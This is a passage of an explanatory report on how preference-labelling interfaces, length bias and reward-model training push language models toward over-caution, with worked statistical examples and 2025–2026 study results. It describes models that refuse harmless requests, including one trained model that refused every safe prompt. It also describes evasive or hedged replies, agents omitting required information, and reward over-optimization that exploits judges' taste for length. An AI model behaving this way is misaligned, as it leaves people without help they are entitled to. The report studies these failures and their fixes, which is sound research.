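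*PRIMEAPE* compared model judges with people. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 percentage points more than people did, but two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them by about 2 points less. In *AudioJudge* (2025), when people had rated two spoken answers equal, model judges preferred the longer one. This preference hardly changed the ranking of the systems, partly because such ties were only about a fifth of the data.

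Developers can exploit a judge's preference for length. In AlpacaEval, an automatic test, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed ones 64.3%. The concise answers may have left out useful material, but a test of models shouldn't depend this heavily on one line in a prompt.

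### Length in reward models

If annotators choose longer answers because they look thorough, a reward model can learn to reward length itself. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied RLHF on three datasets and concluded that it relied "to a surprising extent" on making answers longer. Some of the apparent improvement from training may therefore have come from added length.

AlpacaEval's results are consistent with this. When Dubois and colleagues corrected its scores for length, the models that fell furthest were openly available ones trained with RLHF. Their developers may have trained them to do well on AlpacaEval, in which case the models learned the preferences of an LLM judge rather than those of people.

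Developers can test whether a reward model favours padding by comparing answers of similar length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used a model to rewrite an answer as a broad overview with little detail, then to write a specific version of about the same length. A reward model that scores the overview higher is rewarding breadth or vagueness, not word count. This matters because removing one bias may strengthen another, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes as redirecting "optimization pressure".

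### How a length correction works

A statistical correction estimates how much length affects the outcome, then predicts which model would win if the answers were equally long. Suppose annotators compare two models 200 times. Model W often writes long answers, and model D is usually brief.

| Comparisons | W's answer | D's answer | W's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 words | 100 words | 62 |
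| 100 | 200 words | 200 words | 45 |

W wins 107 of the 200 comparisons, or 53.5%. To separate the models from their lengths, add a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(W wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s + g × d)))

Here, s is W's lead in score when the answers are equally long, and g is the weight on length. The length difference, d, is W's word count minus D's, divided by their combined word count. The correction takes three steps.

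1. When both answers have 200 words, d is 0. W wins 45 of these comparisons, so s = ln(45/55) = −0.20.
2. When W writes 300 words and D writes 100, d is 200/400 = 0.5. W wins 62, so s + 0.5g = ln(62/38) = 0.49, which gives g = 1.38.
3. Setting d to 0 removes the effect of length. W's corrected win rate is 45%, so D now ranks higher.

With many models and thousands of votes, no set of scores fits every result exactly, so software finds the values that fit best.

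LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, correcting for length and for counts of headings, lists and bold text. Length had a weight of 0.249, and none of the other weights was above 0.031. At that weight, a model whose answer is one unit longer on the normalised length scale has a 56% chance of beating an otherwise equal model. After correction for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

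The AlpacaEval correction gives each model its own length weight and adds a term for the difficulty of each instruction. It also limits the effect of very large length differences. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena votes also favour longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove that the correction removed the right amount of length bias.

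*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that a correction needs both long and short answers from each model. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If W had always written 300 words and D always 100, the example would provide only one equation, s + 0.5g = 0.49. More votes on such pairs couldn't show whether W was the better model or only wrote longer answers.

### When the extra length was useful

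These corrections can also remove deserved credit. In the invented example, the 100 comparisons with a long answer from W might have involved harder questions that needed 300 words. Annotators would then have been right to prefer W, but the regression would still attribute its extra wins to length and remove them.

LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may rise together and that its analysis can't separate them. For example, an answer to a reasoning problem may be longer and better because it explains each step. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly. Arena later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers and said that analysis was also observational.

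*Remembered as Brief* (2026) shows that shorter answers can leave out critical information. Researchers told models that a user preferred short answers, then checked which items the models left out. The median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. GPT-6 Luna shortened its answers less, from 162 words to 108, and its share of critical items fell only from 97% to 94%. Both models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, so much, but not all, of the lost text was less important.

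### What length does to each kind of caution

The ibuprofen answers show how the effect of length depends on the kind of caution. The table shows how often other replies would beat the 24-word direct answer if only length affected annotators' choices, using the invented length weight of 1.38.

| Reply compared with the direct answer | Words | Chance of winning from length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal: "I'm sorry, I can't give medical advice." | 7 | 32% |
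| The direct answer with "probably" added | 25 | 51% |
| Answer B, with its hedge and warnings | 33 | 55% |

Length bias counts heavily against a bare refusal, hardly affects an answer with a one-word hedge, and helps an answer padded with warnings. It can help or hurt an evasive reply, which might be one short question or a long paragraph of generalities. A refusal can also gain from being longer, which fits Pasch's finding that longer refusals won more often, although the extra words may have included a useful explanation.

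In the clinical data, length was also associated with the type of caution. Elhassan and colleagues found refusals in 5.1% of the shorter answers and 1.6% of the longer ones. They found escalation, such as directing someone to urgent care, in 5.1% of the shorter answers and 7.5% of the longer ones. Both behaviours were rare and explained little of the clinicians' choices. The researchers did not test whether adding a warning made an answer more likely to win.

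Length can't explain every preference for caution either. GPT-4V favoured hedged image descriptions even when Liang and colleagues compared answers of nearly equal length.

Correcting for length can make refusals look better than they are. Suppose the seven-word refusal wins 10% of its comparisons with the direct answer. With the same length weight, the correction raises its win rate to 19%, as though annotators had rejected it partly for being short. But the refusal is short because it leaves out the answer, which is a good reason to reject it. The correction would also lower the score of an answer that was longer because it included a warning the reader needed.

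## How do tilted labels become an over-cautious model?

Reinforcement learning can turn a small lean toward caution in the labels into a strong tendency in the model. A model can also become over-cautious when annotators have judged every answer correctly, if the data has too few examples in which the cautious answer loses. OpenAI researchers reported this problem in 2024. Safety data made up only about 1% of their reward model's training data, but a gap in the safety data produced a model that refused every safe request in their test.

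### How training enlarges a small lead

Suppose 55 of 100 annotators choose the cautious answer to a question. A reward model using the Bradley-Terry formula scores that answer 0.20 points higher than the other, which predicts the same 55% share. At this stage, its preference for caution is no stronger than the labels'.

Reinforcement learning doesn't try to reproduce that share. Without the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model would end up giving the cautious answer every time. If training continues until no change can improve the balance between reward and penalty, then

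odds of the cautious answer after training = odds before training × exp(lead / penalty weight)

The table shows the result for a model that starts out giving the two answers equally often.

| Penalty weight | Cautious answers if 55% of labels favour caution | Cautious answers if 45% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

These two label shares come from the earlier example of forced choice, where annotators with no preference either weren't counted or mostly picked the cautious answer. At a penalty weight of 0.1, a ten-point difference in the labels becomes a 76-point difference in the model's answers. The formula amplifies a bias toward direct answers just as much.

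Real training usually stops before this point, and a real model chooses among countless answers instead of two, but the direction of the effect is well established. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the general problem over-optimization. The reward model's score is a proxy for what users want, and continually raising that score makes the model better at first and then worse.

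Researchers can look for over-optimization by splitting the preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, and then training the language model against one reward model while tracking its scores on both. When Bai and colleagues did this, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second after about 150,000 training samples. The check catches quirks specific to one reward model but, like the earlier test on held-out choices, would miss an interface bias.

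### The model that refused everything

Mu and colleagues, who also reported the case of the American suicide hotline, started with a large set of comparisons that covered only helpfulness and included no requests for unsafe content. They then collected human safety labels on about 6,700 conversations. Some ended in requests the model should refuse, such as one for malicious code. Others ended in safe requests on the same subjects, such as one to classify a hateful text.

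For each prompt, an annotator drew four answers from a model and scored each from 1 to 7. The researchers asked for scores that varied as much as possible, so annotators could replace an answer that was too similar to the others. Annotators also supplied an ideal answer, which counted as a 7. The researchers then paired the answers, with the higher-scoring one as the winner, and trained a reward model on both these pairs and the helpfulness data.

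The first language model trained this way refused every safe prompt in the evaluation. It also had a perfect safety score, because a model that refuses everything never produces anything harmful. A team that checked only for harmful output would have thought the training had gone well.

The researchers traced the fault to the answers that annotators had drawn. Only a third of the data on safe prompts included a badly scored refusal, so the training set had three times as many good examples of refusals as bad ones. The set contained safe prompts and prompts that called for a plain refusal, 2,679 of each. If every prompt that called for a refusal supplied one good refusal and a third of the safe prompts supplied one bad refusal, there would be 2,679 good refusals and 893 bad ones.

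### Three wins for every loss

Suppose a reward model can't distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones and learns only how often refusals win overall. If refusals win three comparisons in the training data for each one they lose, the training loss is lowest when the model scores refusals above the alternative by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points, on every prompt. The model would then give a refusal a 75% chance of beating a good recipe when a user asks how to make soup.

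Optimisation would increase that lead too. With a penalty weight of 0.2, a model that initially refused 5% of safe prompts would end up refusing 93%.

On safe prompts, OpenAI's reward model scored refusals almost the same as helpful answers on average, rather than a full point higher like this imaginary one, probably because the other 99% of its data rewarded helpfulness. But the near-tie was enough to produce a model that always refused. Mu and colleagues write that the near-tie made the reward easier to exploit.

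A model can become over-cautious when refusals and helpful answers to safe prompts get the same score, as in this invented example. On unsafe prompts, a refusal scores 3 and a harmful answer scores −3. On safe prompts, a refusal and a helpful answer both score 1. If half the prompts are safe, a model that always refuses averages 2 points, and so does a model that refuses only when it should, so learning to tell the prompts apart doesn't raise the average. A stock refusal is also easier to produce than a good answer and can't contain a factual error that lowers its score, so training may well produce a model that always refuses.

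A model can become over-cautious this way even if its annotators don't prefer caution. An annotator could correctly give 7 to both a refusal to write malware and a helpful summary of a crime novel, but never see a refusal to summarise the novel. The annotators also gave ratings, so they didn't have to pick a winner from each pair. A tie button or a finer scale would have made no difference, because annotators can't mark down a refusal they aren't shown.

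The fault lay in which answers reached the annotators, so strictly this isn't interface bias. But it came from the design of the task, and it had a larger effect than any change to the buttons described so far. Ordinary pairwise data could have the same gap. If both answers to every safe prompt are attempts to help, the data can show which attempt is better, but not that refusing would be worse than either.

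### Putting the losing refusals back

The researchers repaired the data by hand, replacing one of the worse answers to every safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They then retrained the reward model, and the next language model no longer refused everything. Because the other labels stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the missing refusals had caused the worst of the problem.

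Mu and colleagues then compared three models. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which model had produced them. The prompts included 283 that were safe to answer and 70 that called for a refusal.

| Training | Safe prompts the model didn't refuse | Replies with no disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 98.1% | 93.6% |
| Helpfulness data and corrected human safety labels | 84.7% | 100% |
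| Helpfulness data and rule-based rewards | 97.0% | 97.3% |

The model trained on the corrected human labels still refused about 15% of safe prompts. It refused, for example, to answer a question about the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, presumably because of the word "stealing".

However, alarming words were probably not the main difficulty. Most of the safe prompts in the human evaluation came from XSTest, a public test of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. This model refused only 4.5% of the 198 XSTest prompts, or about nine, by an automated count. If that rate holds for the human evaluation, the model must have refused around 34 of the other 85 safe prompts (40%), which came from real conversations that a moderation model had flagged. The estimate is rough because it combines two ways of grading, but it suggests that a model can do well on XSTest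 and still refuse many sensitive requests that deserve an answer.

Training on the human safety labels also reduced disallowed content, as OpenAI intended. On a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automated check found disallowed content in 31% of replies from the helpfulness-only model, 4% with rule-based rewards, and 0.2% with human safety labels. Mu and colleagues combined safety and willingness to answer into a single score that weights them equally. Rule-based rewards scored 97.1 and human labels scored 91.7. A developer who considers a harmful reply much worse than a needless refusal might still choose the human-label model.

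### Rules applied during training

Rule-based rewards replace the human safety comparisons with simple checks that a language model applies to each reply during training. The method has four steps.

1. The researchers write a policy that says how the model should respond to each kind of request. It should comply with safe ones, refuse most unsafe ones briefly, and decline requests about self-harm with sympathy.
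2. They break the policy into statements that are true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "states that it can't comply" and "criticises the user".
3. A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability that each statement is true.
4. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

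total reward = reward model's score + w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + …

To set the weights, the researchers generated replies whose correct order they already knew. For a request the model should refuse, these might include an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and a reply that complies. A program then adjusted the weights so that, as far as possible, each reply scored at least one point higher than every worse reply.

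For example, suppose the reward model gives 1.0 to a useful reply about stealing bases and 0.9 to a refusal, a lead of only 0.1. The grader estimates the probability that each reply "states that it can't comply" at 5% for the useful reply and 95% for the refusal. If that statement has a weight of −1 on safe prompts, the totals become 0.95 and −0.05, and the useful reply leads by 1.0.

This method avoids the gap in the human data because it scores replies as the model writes them. The model loses reward the first time it refuses a safe prompt in training, even if no dataset contained such a refusal. The rules can also correct a reward model that already scores refusals too highly. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety labels, over-refusals fell by about 16 percentage points in a smaller language model.

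People still make the important decisions. The researchers wrote the policy and labelled 518 replies by hand to test and improve the grader's instructions. A weak grader can also add its own bias. On safe prompts, the rewards based on the smallest grader ranked a worse reply above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons, compared with 1.5% for the largest. Models trained with smaller graders also refused more safe prompts.

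Refusals suit this method because a grader can recognise one without knowing anything about the subject. A rule against needless hedging would be harder to apply, because the grader would have to know how firmly the evidence supports a yes to decide whether "it may be fine to take both" is too weak.

### What reward models learn from Anthropic's data

Independent researchers studied what models learn from Anthropic's public comparison data in *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025). The data comes from the project that produced the company's evasive early assistant. OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had trained one reward model on three other datasets and another on those plus Anthropic's. To compare the two, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label the dialogues for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, then estimated how many points each feature was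 worth when the prompt stayed the same.

Before training on Anthropic's data, the reward model scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being equal. Afterwards it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, enough to win 89% of comparisons. The reward for refusing also increased, while the reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. These results show that the model learned to reward harmlessness and refusing, as Anthropic intended, but not whether it rewarded them too much.

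The second reward model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs. In most of these pairs the first reward model had also scored it higher, and GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators in only 34% of the pairs where both models did so. Some of these labels were probably mistakes or close calls. Scattered mistakes can have little effect on a reward model, but it is likely to learn a bias toward caution that annotators share, because that bias is consistent.

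Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the labels themselves. They read a random sample of about 4,200 replies that had won comparisons in the "harmless" part of the data, and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or said that it didn't understand.
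- 43.7% were harmful, and had won because the other reply was worse.

An annotator who prefers a confused reply to a toxic one makes a sensible choice, but the data records only that the confused reply was preferred. A model trained on that data can learn that confusion is a good response to a difficult question.

The researchers tested this on three small, older models, chosen because none had had extensive safety training. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. They trained some versions on only the "helpful" part of Anthropic's data and others on all of it, then tested them on XSTest, which also includes unsafe prompts.

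| Model | Refused safe prompts, helpful data only | Refused safe prompts, full data | Refused unsafe prompts, full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 34% | 61% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16% | 44% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26% | 63% |

The harmlessness data caused the refusals. However, the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the models' replies were often apologies for not understanding. Many of the replies they counted are therefore closer to evasion than to open refusal, which fits the large share of confused replies among those annotators preferred.

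The models also refused more often when a prompt named certain groups of people. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that used the word "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part of Anthropic's data than in the helpful part. When the researchers removed every prompt containing any of 50 such terms, the refusal rate on safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, though it rose slightly for Pythia.

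This resembles the gap in OpenAI's data. The models' training data contained these words mostly in hostile conversations, with few examples where annotators preferred a helpful answer to a safe question about the same people. Chehbouni and colleagues changed the training conversations, including the prompts and the question put to annotators, so we can't tell from their results how much the comparison screen contributed.

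### Over-refusal rates in 2026

In 2023, several prominent chat models refused harmless requests because of a single word. One was asked how to kill a Linux process, which means closing a program, and replied that it couldn't help to harm processes "or any other living being". Lambert thinks it is inaccurate to blame such failures on RLHF alone. Developers' guidelines for choosing training data also set the balance between safety and usefulness, and a deployed chatbot's behaviour depends on its standing instructions and separate filters.

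Language models now refuse far fewer harmless requests. For the system card of Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic tested its models in seven languages on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. It ran each test twice, once through its API with no system prompt and once with the system prompt used on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, no instructions | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Safe replies to harmful requests, no instructions | Safe replies to harmful requests, claude.ai |
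|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.3% | 98.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.7% | 99.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.9% | 99.5% |

Each model refused harmless requests more often on claude.ai, even though the model itself was the same. A few paragraphs of standing instructions can therefore make a model more cautious without any new labels.

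The trade-off between safety and over-refusal persists. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI, however, found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models while refusing fewer harmless ones and adding fewer needless caveats.

Filters outside the model can cause many more refusals than the model does. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed queries on some topics to an older model. It said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes for harmless requests. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the older model took over on about 8% of its tasks, most often on science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly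 all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic later cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's 0.01% figure for Fable 5 excludes all these blocks because the company ran that test without the filters.

In *RefusalBench* (May 2026), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues sent 141 questions about protein design to 19 models. The questions came in sets of three, asking for the same kind of work on a harmless protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or a strictly controlled organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Since a third of the questions were about harmless proteins, the model with the highest rate must have refused at least 84% of those, even if it refused all the others.

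Almost all refusals through Anthropic's service came with the same safety-policy reason. Weidener and colleagues think this suggests that the service has a few standard refusals built in, rather than that the model judged each case. If so, these refusals are weak evidence of how annotators labelled the model's training data.

A low refusal rate can also hide caution, or a failure to spot danger. Weidener and colleagues therefore measured how well each model separated risky questions from harmless ones. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score zero on this measure. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, though it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models sometimes hedged on the riskiest questions but still helped, and those answers look like ordinary compliance if only refusals are counted.

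## Which interface designs reduce the bias?

Researchers have tried several alternatives to the plain forced choice, and some make annotators agree more often. But these studies didn't measure how often refusals or hedges won, so they can't show which design reduces needless caution. The closest evidence comes from a privacy project whose annotators marked answers that withheld too much as well as answers that revealed too much.

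Agreement is a poor substitute for that count, because a screen that biased everyone toward refusals would raise it too.

A new interface changes what annotators see or which responses they can give. Developers can also address the bias without changing the interface, by telling annotators to mark down evasive replies, correcting the results for length, or adding rule-based rewards during training.

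### Ties, "both bad" and "unsure"

An extra button lets annotators who have no preference avoid recording one, but its wording matters. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators compared two answers with a reference solution in view and could choose A, B, "tie" (both answers were equally good) or "both bad / cannot judge".

If both answers to the ibuprofen question are refusals and the interface has only a tie button, the pair looks the same in the data as two good answers. A "both bad" button lets annotators show the developer that refusing was a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula can't use that information, but the developer can pair one of the refusals with a direct answer and collect a new comparison. This would supply an example of a refusal losing, which OpenAI's safety data lacked.

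"Unsure" probably deserves its own button. An annotator who can't judge a drug dose may think both answers are fine.

The most relevant experiments on "not sure" buttons come from research on image quality. Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues (2023) report in *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* that adding a "not sure" option to a choice between two images improves the performance of these methods. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) cites earlier work in which the same option reduced stress and fatigue.

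Forcing annotators to choose may also help. In *Forced choice and ordinal discrete rating assessment of image quality* (1997), people who had to pick the better of two images chose the uncompressed one 66.8% of the time. A rating scale was significantly worse at detecting such small differences. The study didn't test a tie button, but people might well have used one even when they had a weak but real preference.

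### How a tie enters the Bradley-Terry model

The simplest methods leave ties out or count each one as half a win for each side. *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model from the company Cohere, used half-wins to compare models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two older methods that give ties their own probability.

Rao and Kupper proposed the first in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences, so a lead has to pass a threshold before it produces a win. Write d for A's score minus B's, and t for the threshold. Then

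P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − t)))

P(B wins) = 1/(1 + exp(d + t))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie.

Davidson's method, from 1970, gives ties a weight, v, alongside the two answers:

P(A wins) = exp(d/2)/Z

P(B wins) = exp(−d/2)/Z

P(tie) = 2v/Z

Here Z is the sum of the three numerators, exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + 2v, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each method becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula when its parameter, t or v, is zero.

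Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assumed that equally good answers tie half the time, which makes t about 1.10 and v equal to 1. With those values, the formulas give these rounded probabilities:

| A's lead in score | Rao and Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
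| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 2 | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |

In Davidson's version, the odds of one answer beating the other among annotators who pick a winner are exp(d), however many ties there are. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains that the formula therefore splits into two parts, one for whether the annotator picks a winner and one for which answer wins. Rao and Kupper's threshold affects both parts.

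In the earlier example of 100 annotators, 33 prefer the direct answer, 27 prefer the cautious one and 40 have no preference. The table shows how much the cautious answer's lead varies by treatment, with t and v fitted to the 40 ties.

| Treatment of the 40 | Cautious answer's lead in score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | −0.20 |
| Count half a win for each side | −0.12 |
| Davidson | −0.20 |
| Rao and Kupper | −0.14 |
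| Force a choice, and 70% pick the cautious answer | +0.20 |

Every method that accepts ties keeps the direct answer ahead. Having the button matters much more here than the formula behind it.

For a single pair, Davidson's method gives the same lead as leaving the ties out. The results differ when one model learns from many pairs, because each tie is then evidence that two scores should be close. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and summarisation with versions of direct preference optimization. Performance fell when they added near-tied pairs to the training data as ordinary wins and losses, but not when they added the same pairs as ties. The models trained with ties also stayed closer to where they had started.

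That second effect could limit the growth of a bias toward caution. Reinforcement learning amplifies differences in score, so when annotators can't choose between two responses and the scores are equal, training wouldn't push the model toward either one. But Chen and colleagues didn't study caution, and they used automatic scores, not people, to decide which pairs were close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), which applied a similar method to reward models, calls for datasets in which people have labelled the ties.

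### Do ties invite low effort?

The main objection to a tie button, raised by Krosnick, is that people may press it to avoid thinking. Annotators paid a fixed sum per comparison have a reason to do so, because they earn more per hour by working faster.

Votes on Chatbot Arena suggest that laziness doesn't explain most ties there. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes and found a median tie rate of 11.4%. Ties were more common when the two models were closely matched (the correlation between the tie rate and the gap between the models was −0.575). If users pressed the tie button at random to save effort, ties would be spread more evenly. However, Arena users are volunteers and gain nothing by hurrying.

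A developer can make declaring a tie take as much work as choosing an answer. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) required annotators to explain every judgement, including ties, in at least 12 words. The interface also showed a warning if an annotator declared a tie after marking different faults in the two answers. The researchers reviewed every "unsure" label by hand before dropping it.

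A tie may do little harm even when an annotator chooses it out of laziness. If the developer leaves it out of training, the developer loses a vote and the money spent on it, but such ties favour caution only if annotators who would have chosen the direct answer press the tie button more often than those who would have chosen the cautious one.

### Strength of preference and sliders

Interfaces can also let annotators say how much better one answer is, so that developers can drop or discount weak preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had called an answer "much better" favoured the same one three days later 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers used only the strong preferences to test models. The percentages are consistent with 34 of 46 comparisons and 17 of 29, so chance could easily explain the gap.

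For *Command A*, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 and could mark common faults. They then chose among five options from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. The extra grades didn't change how the models ranked, but the developers found that the grades helped annotators feel confident in their choices.

Dropping weak preferences reduces the bias toward caution only if those preferences tend to favor cautious answers. If annotators slightly prefer direct answers but strongly reject the occasional dangerous one, keeping only strong preferences would increase the share of the data that favors caution.

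*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) replaces the buttons with sliders. For each answer, the annotator sets one percentage for support and another for opposition. Together these can't exceed 100, and the remainder counts as hesitation. Someone who likes the direct ibuprofen answer but can't check it might enter 50% support and 10% opposition, leaving 40% hesitation, whereas a forced choice would record only a win or a loss.

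Du divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five, one for each format, and gave them 1,000 examples from each of three datasets.

| | Two options | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Agreement with their own labels a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |

The rise from 0.67 to 0.79 is the 17.9% gain that Du reports over binary labels. But each group had only five people, so one unusually careful or erratic annotator could move the average a lot. Surprisingly, setting four sliders also took less time than clicking one of two buttons. Du thinks the slider group worked faster because they didn't have to force difficult decisions, but that group may just have contained quicker workers.

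The agreement figures may not be comparable. Du's formula for agreement between slider settings adds up the distances between annotators but, as printed, divides by twice the number of pairs, so two people with completely opposite settings would still score 0.5. If the 0.79 comes from that formula, some of the gain comes from how agreement was calculated, not from annotators agreeing more.

A model trained on the slider data scored higher for both safety and helpfulness than one trained on binary choices. Neither score shows whether it refused or hedged less.

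### Asking about help and harm separately

When an interface asks only "Which answer is better?", each annotator has to decide how much weight to give safety relative to helpfulness. Asking about the two separately lets the developer set that weight. It should also weaken the prominence effect, because annotators don't have to combine both qualities into a single choice.

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected answers both to a single question about which response is better and to separate questions about helpfulness and safety. In one example, a user asks for the most effective poisons, and one response begins to comply while the other refuses. The refusal is labeled better overall and safer, but the other response is labeled more helpful. People produced the dataset's 166,800 preference labels with help from AI.

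Safe RLHF, a related project, uses the two kinds of label to train one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, which the researchers call cost. The training objective is to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping expected harm below a limit. Once an answer is safe enough, making it safer doesn't increase its reward, so an extra warning that makes it less useful should lower its reward.

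That benefit can disappear if the safety question forces annotators to choose one answer. Both ibuprofen answers are safe for most adults, but an annotator who has to choose will probably pick the one that tells everyone to see a doctor, and the data will then contain a safety advantage that hardly exists. Suppose annotators give the direct answer a lead of 0.8 for helpfulness, and the forced safety question gives the cautious answer a lead of 1.0. If the developer adds the two scores, the cautious answer wins by 0.2, whereas the direct answer would win by 0.8 if annotators had rated safety a tie.

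Ji and colleagues also labelled each answer separately as safe or unsafe, which can prevent this mistake. If both answers are safe, the developer can ignore which one is safer.

Their two sets of labels could also provide a simple test of interface bias. For pairs with both a single overall label and separate labels, a researcher could count how often the refusal wins overall but loses on helpfulness, then check whether those requests were safe.

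### Recording what a cautious answer leaves out

PrivacyAlign treats excess caution as an error. It covers AI agents that write emails and messages using a person's private files. In one case, an aid worker asks an agent to write a logistics officer an email listing the families who need extra rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One draft contains only this information, and the other adds the children's malnutrition measurements, which the officer doesn't need.

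Under each draft, annotators can tick "Leaks Sensitive Information" and "Misses Relevant Information". For each fault they tick, they must write a description of at least six words. They then say which draft is better. A draft that protected the children's records but left out the registration numbers would be marked "Misses Relevant Information". This kind of caution is closest to evasion, since the recipient gets less than the task requires.

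Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs from 599 people, whom they paid £10 an hour. Pairs of annotators agreed about as often on omissions as on leaks:

| Label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Leak | 78.4% | 0.558 |
| Omission | 75.8% | 0.120 |

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa for omissions largely to their rarity. Annotators marked only 16.5% of drafts as leaving something out, and two people who ticked that box at random at that rate would already agree 72% of the time, mostly by both leaving it blank. But judging from their numbers, when one annotator marked an omission, a second marked the same draft only about a quarter of the time. People seem to find it much harder to agree on missing information than on a leak.

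The interface may explain some of the bias toward cautious answers. Annotators saw the two drafts but not the files behind them, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other draft included the missing fact. Two equally evasive drafts could both pass. Showing annotators either a list of what the task requires or a reference answer would help.

The interface also encouraged caution by instructing annotators, in a line above the preference buttons, to put privacy first. Annotators who followed this instruction and chose a draft that withheld too much could still record that fault in the omission box.

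Tamber and colleagues then trained three small models with two rewards. The first came from a reward model trained on the overall preferences and the leak labels, but not the omission labels. The second came from a language model that read all the annotations for a prompt, including the omission labels and written explanations, before comparing new drafts. Two other language models, which were also given human annotations, judged the results.

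| Model | Omissions before training | After training without omission labels | After training with all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49.4% | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 59.3% | 48.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 53.4% | 62.4% | 51.2% |

Both rewards cut leaks sharply. For Qwen3-8B, the leak rate fell from 75% to 47% with the first reward and 41% with the second. But models trained without the omission labels learned to leak less partly by withholding more, even though training penalised very short drafts in both cases.

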